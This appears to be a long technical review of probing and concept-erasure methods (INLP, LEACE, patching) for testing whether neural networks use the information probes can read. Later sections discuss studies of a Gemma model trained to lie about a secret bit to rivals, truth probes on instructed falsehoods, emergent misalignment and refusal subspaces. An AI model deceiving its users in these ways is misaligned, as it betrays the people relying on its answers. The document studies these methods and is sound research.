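Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that require an updated answer after every input symbol. In the parity task, the answer is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it is the current order of three objects as they are swapped and rotated, which has six possibilities. In the bracket task, it is the number of open brackets, from zero to ten. Jiang used five types of network: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which also carry a running state from one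 symbol to the next. Each network had four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Jiang trained four copies of each type on each task, for a total of 60 networks.

Jiang removed one probe direction and refitted the probe. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. For example, it stayed at 1.000 for the bracket-tracking transformer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on the parity task. The answer could still be decoded with a new probe even after every direction in a probe's weight matrix was removed, which meant ten directions for the bracket task.

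Removing one direction lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, but by only 0% to 4.9% on the other two tasks. The usual interpretation is that the networks needed their count of open brackets but not their record of parity.

The doubled label h = (y, y) shows what is wrong with this reading. Suppose the removal deletes the first coordinate. If the later layers read that coordinate, performance collapses although y is still available in the other one. If they read the second coordinate, nothing happens, even when the model depends on y completely. The behavioural result therefore has to be read together with the refitted probe:

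| | Performance falls more than in the controls | Performance stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe recovers the label | The model is sensitive to this direction, but the label is still available | No conclusion about the label |
| Refitted probe fails | The model needs something in the removed subspace | The model can do without a linearly readable label at this layer |

Jiang then ran INLP until new probes fell to chance or the loop had removed 100 directions, and deleted the subspace spanned by those directions from the running network. Because chance accuracy differs between tasks, Jiang reported the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the gap between the original accuracy and chance. On a two-way task, a relative drop of 0.71 takes a network from 100% accuracy to 64.5%.

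On the parity and permutation tasks, nine of the ten combinations of task and network type had average relative drops between 0.78 and 0.98. Removing random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 0.039. So the networks needed directions in these subspaces, which removing a single direction had not shown.

The same happened in two small pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity. Removing the INLP subspace lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. In Mamba, removing a single direction had lowered it by only 0.02%.

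These removals were incomplete. The loop could remove at most 256 directions, and only four of 16 runs across both pretrained models and two tasks reached chance within that limit. On parity, refitted probes still averaged 0.538 for Pythia and 0.635 for Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower limits on those that complete removal would cause. The drops also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

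In all these tasks, the probe predicts the same answer that the network has to give. On the parity and permutation tasks, Jiang mostly removed this information near the end of the network, where any network that solves the task must hold the answer in some form. The large drops are therefore expected, but they show how the test behaves when the right result is almost certain. Removing one direction gives a false negative, which removing a large subspace usually avoids.

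One parity network, a four-layer Mamba, was an exception. After INLP removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe scored 0.514, but the network still solved the task. The network probably didn't rebuild the answer, because so little computation remains after that layer. Its output layer may have used a signal that logistic regression misses, such as a cut-off between two classes with equal averages, or the final normalisation may have exposed a nonlinear trace.

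A related experiment shows how easily a small drop can be mistaken for proof that a model doesn't need a variable. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers to predict the next bracket, which requires the type of the most recent open bracket but not the number of open brackets (the nesting depth). Removing the probe's directions for nesting depth had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

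The attention result is strong evidence about what these transformers rely on, and it doesn't depend on erasing anything from the activations. The depth result is weaker, because only a refitted probe could show whether the removal had hidden depth. Interventions on attention suggested that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends, so a direction can contribute to a computation without being necessary for it.

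### When removal takes too much

Removing more directions makes it more likely that the label is gone, but also that other information is gone too. Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes that researchers can remove a property without removing anything else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can fail badly at this when the concept is correlated with the model's task.

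In the most favourable case, some coordinates carry only the concept, others carry only the task, and the concept coordinates are enough to predict the concept perfectly. A probe then doesn't require the task coordinates, but a maximum-margin classifier still uses them if they help to separate the examples closest to the boundary.

For example, let each activation be (t, c), where the sign of t gives the task label and the sign of c gives the concept. Suppose 40% of examples are at (1, 1), 40% at (−1, −1), 10% at (−1, 3) and 10% at (1, −3), so task and concept agree 80% of the time. The second coordinate separates the concept's classes perfectly, with the nearest points at distance 1 from the boundary. A probe along (1, 1) increases that distance to 1.41, so a support vector machine learns that direction instead.

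Suppose a task classifier uses only t and therefore ignores the concept. Projecting out (1, 1) sends 80% of the examples to (0, 0), where this classifier can only guess, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. A new concept probe still beats chance, so INLP removes a second direction, which leaves nothing, and the task classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. An amnesic test would wrongly indicate that the classifier had relied on the concept.

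Removing the mean difference between the concept's classes does less harm here. It shrinks the task coordinate of the most common examples from 1 to about 0.48 but leaves every sign unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%. Some task information is always lost when the task and the concept are correlated, because any edit that hides the concept from linear probes must make the average of t equal in both concept classes.

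Kumar and colleagues tested this on four text datasets. They trained each task classifier only on examples with the same concept value, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between task and concept except zero. On two sets of tweets, INLP brought accuracy below 60% when the task and concept labels were correlated.

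Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset, the team could change the concept directly in the text and measure the effect on the classifier's predictions. When the task and concept agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to fall after a few rounds of removal. By then, changing the concept shifted the predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, because the projections had mixed the concept into the coordinates the classifier used.

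A matched random control doesn't detect this error. Removing random directions shows how losing an arbitrary part of its activations affects a model, but here removing the probe's directions does damage because they carry task information correlated with the concept.

Similar side effects occur in current language models. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found that removing a two-dimensional subspace for one kind of refusal often changed other kinds about as much as the targeted kind, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

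### Where BERT uses parts of speech

The choice of erasure method can change which layer appears to use a concept. In 2023, *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT, one layer at a time, with the target words visible. INLP's 360-dimensional edit did the most damage at layer 6. The 17-dimensional LEACE edit had only a mild effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. The paper concluded that BERT's use of parts of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and that the INLP result was difficult to attribute to the concept because the edit was so large.

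The random control in this experiment removed 18 dimensions. That is a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which removed 20 times as many. Elazar and colleagues had earlier used a matched control, subtracting the effect of removing an equal number of random directions at each layer. Their INLP results for visible words peaked at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. Although the experiments used different tag sets and stopping rules, the agreement suggests that the peak at layer 6 came largely from the number of dimensions INLP removed, and that a matched control would have corrected much of the error without a new erasure method.

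The LEACE team also tried to make language models work without any linear information about parts of speech, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. They applied an eraser before every layer because later layers can restore what an edit removes. Each edit also alters the activations that reach the next layer, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on the already edited activations rather than on those of the original model.

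They tested seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, all released by 2023. The results for four of them show the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
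| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the team concluded that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. SAL, the spectral method, did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, although both remove only as many dimensions as the labels require. Unlike LEACE, SAL doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates or restore the average activation after the projection. The team noted that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the models need parts of speech.

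LEACE may also overestimate it. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only word frequencies, not context. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models had a higher loss than this predictor. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than one with no context, so part of the damage probably came from feeding the later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

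### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

In 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the amnesic tests on BERT with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after the targeted removal, followed by its accuracy when the same number of random directions was removed instead. Without any removal, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
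|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses them. With mean projection and LEACE, which make smaller edits, targeted removal did clearly more harm every time. When the team added the correct labels back and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to 96.6–96.8% with these two methods, but only to 87.1% for grammatical role with INLP. This suggests INLP had also deleted other information.

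However, the random control for INLP removed too much. For grammatical role, INLP removed 779 directions, so the team removed 779 random ones for comparison. BERT has only 768 dimensions, so this control deleted everything. INLP's own directions overlapped heavily. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them lowered the rank of the activations by only 425, whereas removing 738 random directions, which are almost always independent, lowers it by 738. INLP's failures in the table therefore partly reflect a control that matched the number of directions rather than the removed rank.

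Elazar and colleagues counted directions in the same way, so their controls were also too harsh. This strengthens their positive findings, since targeted removal did more damage than a random edit of at least the same rank. It is also a reason not to read the near-tie for grammatical role as evidence that BERT doesn't need grammatical role.

All three methods indicate that BERT uses broad parts of speech, but their estimates of how much differ. After subtracting the random control, the loss is 17 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment and warn that outliers can distort the averages that mean projection depends on.

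### A procedure for testing necessity

These results suggest a test that tracks the refitted probe, the model's behaviour and the controls together:

```
choose a label, a layer and a measure of task performance
split the labelled data into parts A, B and C

for each eraser (for example INLP, mean projection and LEACE):
    for each removed rank k that the eraser can produce:
        fit the eraser on A
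        train a new probe on the edited activations of B and score it on C
        run the model with the same edit and record its performance
        repeat the run with many random subspaces of rank k

plot the probe score, the performance and the random results against k
```

The probe and the edit have to act on the same activations, and a mismatch can go unnoticed because it needn't cause a visible error. Jiang points out that a Mamba layer returns its new output and the running sum separately, so a researcher who stores only the running sum is probing activations from one layer earlier. Training probes on standardised coordinates can also cause problems. Converting their weights back to the original coordinates inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary, and the resulting direction may carry so little variance that deleting it can't affect anything.

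Testing only the layer where the probe works best is also risky. On the bracket task, Pythia-160M's probe was most accurate at the last layer, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier. When several layers tie for the highest score, an arbitrary choice between them can decide the result. In the four-layer Mamba, the relative drop was either 0.12 to 0.14 or zero, depending on the layer chosen.

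A random control must have the same rank as the removed subspace, but matching rank may not be enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Removing a random subspace of the same rank as the suspected one reduced the bad behaviour by 0.7%. But the paper acknowledges that the suspected subspace carried a much larger share of the activations than a random one does, and that the control used only one random draw. To address the first problem for single directions, Jiang generated 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. In the four cases with detailed results, removing the probe's direction did more damage than removing any of the 200.

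The whole curve matters because the gap between targeted and random removal changes with the number of dimensions removed. When Jiang removed 32 of 128 dimensions from the bracket-tracking transformer, the relative drop was 0.83 with INLP and 0.04 with random directions. At 100 dimensions, the drops were 0.93 and 0.59, which on their own would suggest that much of the damage came from the size of the edit. No point on the curve combines complete removal with a harmless control. Removing 32 random dimensions did little damage, but INLP's removal was far from complete at that point, since a new probe still beat chance even after 100 dimensions were removed.

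Researchers can calibrate the procedure on two models for which the answer is already known. One should be a classifier that doesn't use the concept, like those of Kumar and colleagues, and the other a network whose task is to report the concept, like Jiang's. A sound test finds no drop in performance for the first and a large drop for the second.

If the erasers still give different results, the report should include the range. INLP tends to overstate how much a model needs a concept because it also removes a lot of other information. LEACE can understate it because the later layers are nonlinear and may recover the concept from traces that no linear probe can detect. For broad parts of speech in BERT's last layer, the estimated drop in word accuracy ranges from 4 to 17 points.

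## When a concept is readable from more dimensions than the model uses

When researchers edit an activation in a running model, the later layers respond as a frozen probe would. Their weights are fixed, so they can't adjust to use another trace of the deleted information, as a refitted probe can. A concept may therefore be readable from dozens of directions while the model's output depends on only one or two of them. Researchers measure this difference by comparing the directions that probes find with the directions that change the model's behaviour.

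### Removing the answer itself

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differ in one noun phrase, which becomes more general, more specific or unrelated. For example, "a poodle barked" implies "a dog barked", but "no poodle barked" doesn't imply "no dog barked". The answer depends on two known features, which are how the two terms are related and whether the surrounding sentence allows a step to a more general term or to a more specific one. The second feature is called monotonicity.

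The team applied amnesic probing to the last-layer activation that enters the classification head. In separate runs, it used INLP to remove the relation, the monotonicity, a combined label for both, and the correct answer. The table covers two versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that had extra training on this kind of reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy before and after removal.

| Label removed | Probe, "help" version | Task, "help" version | Probe, "double" version | Task, "double" version |
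|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 80.6% → 40.2% | 79.8% → 79.9% | 62.7% → 26.2% | 80.0% → 80.2% |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% → 41.4% | 79.8% → 79.7% | 89.8% → 46.5% | 80.2% → 80.2% |
| Both combined | 64.5% → 20.5% | 79.8% → 80.1% | 57.6% → 8.1% | 80.1% → 78.4% |
| Correct answer | 78.1% → 40.6% | 79.8% → 78.2% | 82.8% → 57.9% | 80.2% → 63.7% |

Earlier layers may already have combined the two features into an answer, leaving the features as by-products that the head doesn't need. That could explain the first two rows, but it can't explain the others. The combined label determines the answer, so hiding that label from every linear predictor would also hide the answer, and no classifier can do the task without information about the answer. Yet removing the answer did serious damage only in the "double" version, where the refitted probe had lost the least.

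Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the representation is highly redundant and that INLP removed too few of its dimensions. If the head is linear, as they describe it, redundancy can't be the whole explanation. A linear head that scores 78.2% on the edited activations is itself a successful linear probe, yet the refitted probe scored only 40.6%. But the standard RoBERTa head has a hidden layer, so it could use nonlinear traces. The refitted probes may also have missed a linear signal that the head could still use.

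### Keeping only the probe's directions

The team then reversed the edit. *Mnestic* probing, named as the opposite of amnesic probing, keeps the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else:

h_kept = (h·ŵ₁)ŵ₁ + … + (h·ŵₖ)ŵₖ.

If these directions carry what the head needs, accuracy should recover quickly as k grows. It rose sharply with the first few directions for the correct answer and for the combined label, and almost as sharply with those for the relation. With the directions for monotonicity, it rose only slightly faster than with random ones. This fits the task, since an unrelated term is enough to rule out an implication, while knowing only the monotonicity gives little information about the answer.

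The random controls were erratic, with as few as three random directions sometimes matching the full model's accuracy and sometimes doing far worse. This may be because a classifier needs only the sign of a score, which can stay the same even when an edit shrinks the score almost to zero. A single random draw could therefore make any feature look irrelevant. Accuracy must also recover eventually as more directions are restored, so only the speed of recovery, compared with many random draws, is informative.

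### Necessary and sufficient dimensions

Amnesic probing removes a subspace to test whether it is necessary for the model's performance, while keeping only that subspace tests whether it is sufficient.

Jiang's doubled label, h = (y, y), shows that a coordinate can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose y is 1 or −1 and a later layer takes the sign of the coordinates' sum. The layer still gives the right answer after either coordinate is deleted, so each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the coordinates instead hold two unrelated signs and the later layer multiplies them, deleting either one ruins the output, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

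The tests also limit the number of used dimensions in different ways:

| Test on a subspace of k dimensions | Result | Implication for the used dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Performance falls more than in the controls | The model needs at least one direction in the subspace |
| Remove it | Performance stays the same | The model can manage without the subspace, though it may normally use it |
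| Keep only it | Performance recovers | k dimensions are enough, and fewer might be |
| Keep only it | Performance stays low | The model needs something outside the subspace |

If removing 100 dimensions harms the model's performance, the model does not necessarily use all 100, because one of them could account for all the damage. If the model still performs well when only a subspace is kept, the size of that subspace is an upper limit on how many dimensions the model needs. A researcher can tighten this limit by shrinking the subspace until performance falls. If the network holds copies of the concept, several different subspaces of the smallest sufficient size may work.

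### A patch of 73 dimensions

The clearest upper limit comes from a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and then a new query. They also corrupted each prompt so that the examples no longer showed a consistent relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. Accuracy was 66.0% with clean prompts and 40.0% with corrupted ones.

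They then patched the corrupted run at layer 30, near the end of the network, by copying in part of an activation from the clean run. To choose the part, they measured how the activations covary with the output vectors of the correct answers, which the model uses to score each possible next word. The 73 strongest directions met their threshold of 98% of this covariation.

| Part copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
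|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Chosen subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

A second test injected the activation for a different relation. Injecting it through the chosen subspace redirected 58.8% of answers to the new relation, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no edit.

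Patching the chosen subspace alone thus produces most of the effect. The other 4,023 dimensions produce none of it on their own, but adding them to the patch raises accuracy by another five points. A keep-only test can miss such a contribution because the contribution depends on the rest of the activation.

The 73-dimensional subspace covers 34 relations together, so 73 is not the dimension of any one concept. For any single query, the patch adds only one vector. The subspace's size also depends on the 98% threshold and on the data. The estimate fell from 69 to about 61 as Tang and colleagues used more examples, though it stayed between 68 and 74 when they varied the number of examples in the prompt. They built the subspace close to the output, from the output vectors of the answers, so it may mostly hold the answer words rather than the relation that connects them to the query.

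Tang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of patching, which is that it can steer a model through a subspace the model doesn't normally use. Suppose activations have the form (y, 0) and the later layers respond only to the second coordinate. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Copying only the component along (1, 1) turns the corrupted activation into (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the output may change, even though y normally has no effect on it. Copying the whole activation reveals the problem, because the second coordinate stays at zero and the output doesn't change. In the Llama experiment, copying the whole activation restored more than copying the subspace did, which rules out this extreme case but not a milder one.

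### Directions that later layers respond to

The simplest cause of a gap between readable and used dimensions is that the later layers respond strongly to only some directions. If g is the gradient of an output score with respect to the activation, a small step of size ε along the unit vector ŵ changes that score by about ε(g·ŵ), so for one input only the part of ŵ along g matters. The gradient can differ between inputs, so the used dimensions are roughly those that the gradients span over many inputs. A probe's direction can predict the label well and still be almost perpendicular to all of these gradients.

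*Decodability is Not Causality* compares readable directions with the directions that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses, for a truth probe on statements the model was told to answer falsely. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. It ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" depends on them. The two top-100 lists share 12 features, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

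The next table compares the effect of subtracting 16 features of each kind with that of removing the probe's entire direction. The last column gives the relative change in the original probe's score.

| Edit | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
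| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, since removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length and removing the shared ones only 5.7%. Alignment is a poor guide to which features affect the answer, partly because it ignores how active a feature is. The features in the second row of the table were selected with activity taken into account, and removing them flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction. Gradient size was no better a guide than alignment, perhaps because a gradient predicts only the effect of a small change.

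On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The features evidently push the model towards answering "True", so their effect on its answers doesn't show that it uses them to determine whether a statement is true.

Removing more features didn't always change more answers. The share of flipped answers rose to 0.31 with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 0.10 with all 126 removed. According to the paper, the lowest-ranked features push the output in the opposite direction, so removing them cancels part of the earlier effect. Testing only the full set would have shown about a third of the peak effect. The share of flipped answers also can't be used to count dimensions, because removing the single probe direction flipped more answers than removing 16 shared features, which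 can span up to 16 dimensions.

### Edits too weak to settle the question

Sometimes an apparent gap between the dimensions a probe can read and those the model uses only reflects an incomplete edit. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned this through rewards, removing the probe's direction for the bit at layer 32 of 42 did not change the model's behaviour, and a refitted probe still had an AUROC of 1.000.

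Longer INLP runs did not resolve the matter:

| Directions removed | Refitted probe, layer 24 | Refitted probe, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model still gave allies the right answer at least 99.8% of the time. The scores in the table are the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so even a useless probe scores above 0.5. At layer 32, the 95th percentile for shuffled labels was about 0.58, and the score for the real label never fell below that after any removal. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion. The bit was not confined to one direction, but the experiment does not show whether the model used the deleted directions, the remaining ones or neither.

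Copying whole activations from ally trials into rival trials flipped the model's answers, so something in those activations affects its answers. It could be the bit, the listener's role or the planned answer.

Adding a direction to the activations gave a clearer result in a version of the model that followed written instructions to deceive. At layer 32, a direction fitted on ally and rival trials together gave a better reading of the bit than one fitted only on ally trials, but it had less effect on the model's answers. On rival trials where the bit was 1, pushing the activations along the joint direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while pushing along the ally-only direction moved it between 16% and 93%. The two directions were about 53 degrees apart. Because the true bit and the required answer are always the same on ally trials, the stronger effect may come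 from pushing the model towards a particular answer, so it doesn't show that the model represents truth along the ally-only direction.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, report a similar mismatch in a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by refining its internal state over 16 steps. Probes were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a Sudoku cell broke a row rule, and about 94% accurate at detecting whether a maze path joined the start to the goal. Removing the probe directions had about as much effect as removing random directions, whereas deleting the main state at every step lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 points. They conclude that the network doesn't depend on the probe directions in particular. Jiang's networks are a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, because they depended heavily on information that survived the removal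 of one direction.

Rodrigues and Kang also switched off sparse-autoencoder features. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, and switching off 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. They infer that the computation is spread across the whole state. In a version of the network trained with a different method, the losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points. Reconstruction errors could also explain such close agreement, because the edit replaced each activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, which could have caused most of the loss in both conditions. Running the network on reconstructions with no features switched off would separate the two explanations. The Gemma experiment avoided this problem by subtracting only the chosen features from the activation.

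### Changing behaviour without hiding the concept

An edit can also affect behaviour while leaving a concept fully readable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters represent the language a maths problem is written in. They found language directions from the average activations for 7,500 problems in eleven languages, then removed these directions from activations for 250 other problems. Removing ten dimensions lowered a frozen probe's accuracy from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three models, and to 94.6% in the fourth (chance is about 9%). Refitted probes never fell below 99.7%, even after they removed 100 dimensions chosen for how much they vary between translations.

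The LEACE theorem implies that removing the right ten dimensions would have been enough to hide eleven languages from linear probes. Punglia and colleagues fitted their subspace on one set of problems and ran the probes on another, where the languages' average activations evidently differed in other directions too. Their result is about how well a subspace transfers between datasets. It doesn't show that language needs more than ten dimensions, and it gives no minimum for the guarding rank or the number of dimensions the model uses.

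To study behaviour, they edited Qwen2.5-7B as it read the problems, shrinking the language component in the middle layers and enlarging it in later ones. Without any edit, the model answered 62.8% of the problems correctly, and 99.8% of its responses were in the language of the problem. The most accurate of 37 settings, a ten-dimensional edit, raised accuracy to 65.8% but reduced the share of responses in the right language to 80.6%. The share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A one-dimensional edit raised that share to 64.2%, though they chose this setting on the same problems they used for the final score.

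A refitted probe can compensate for a shrunken component, but the model's later layers can't. The shift in output language suggests that the model is sensitive to something in the ten dimensions, even though a probe can also read the language from many others.

The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning. When the team switched the worked examples in the prompt to English without editing the activations, accuracy on nine other languages rose by 1.8 points and the share of responses in the right language fell by 65 points. Editing the activations may have helped mainly by shifting the model towards a language in which it does maths better.

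### Use without a good probe

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. Such a network divides the image into patches and keeps an activation for each, plus a separate summary activation from which it predicts the count. Huang and Chang copied activations between images and also trained probes to read the count.

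In the middle layers, probes on patches containing a shape were poor at predicting the total number of shapes. But when Huang and Chang copied the activation of one shape from an image with two shapes onto the same shape in an image with one, the model's prediction changed from one to two. The target image still contained one shape, so the copied activation must have carried information about the rest of its original image. In the final layers, probes on the same patches were over 90% accurate, but copying those activations had no effect.

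Probes could also read the count from the summary activation with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that activation changed the prediction only near the end. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the patches into the summary, so later updates can override a copied value. They think this transfer is over by the final layers, and that the count in the patches is left over from earlier computation. They describe this explanation as preliminary.

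The copied information was often incomplete. With three shapes in the source image and one in the target, copying the shared shape raised the prediction from one to two but never to three. A single patch may therefore hold only part of the total, which would explain why it can influence the prediction even though a probe on it does badly. The probes may also have missed a weak signal because they had only about 750 training images for 768 coordinates, although the same amount of data was enough for over 90% accuracy in the final layers.
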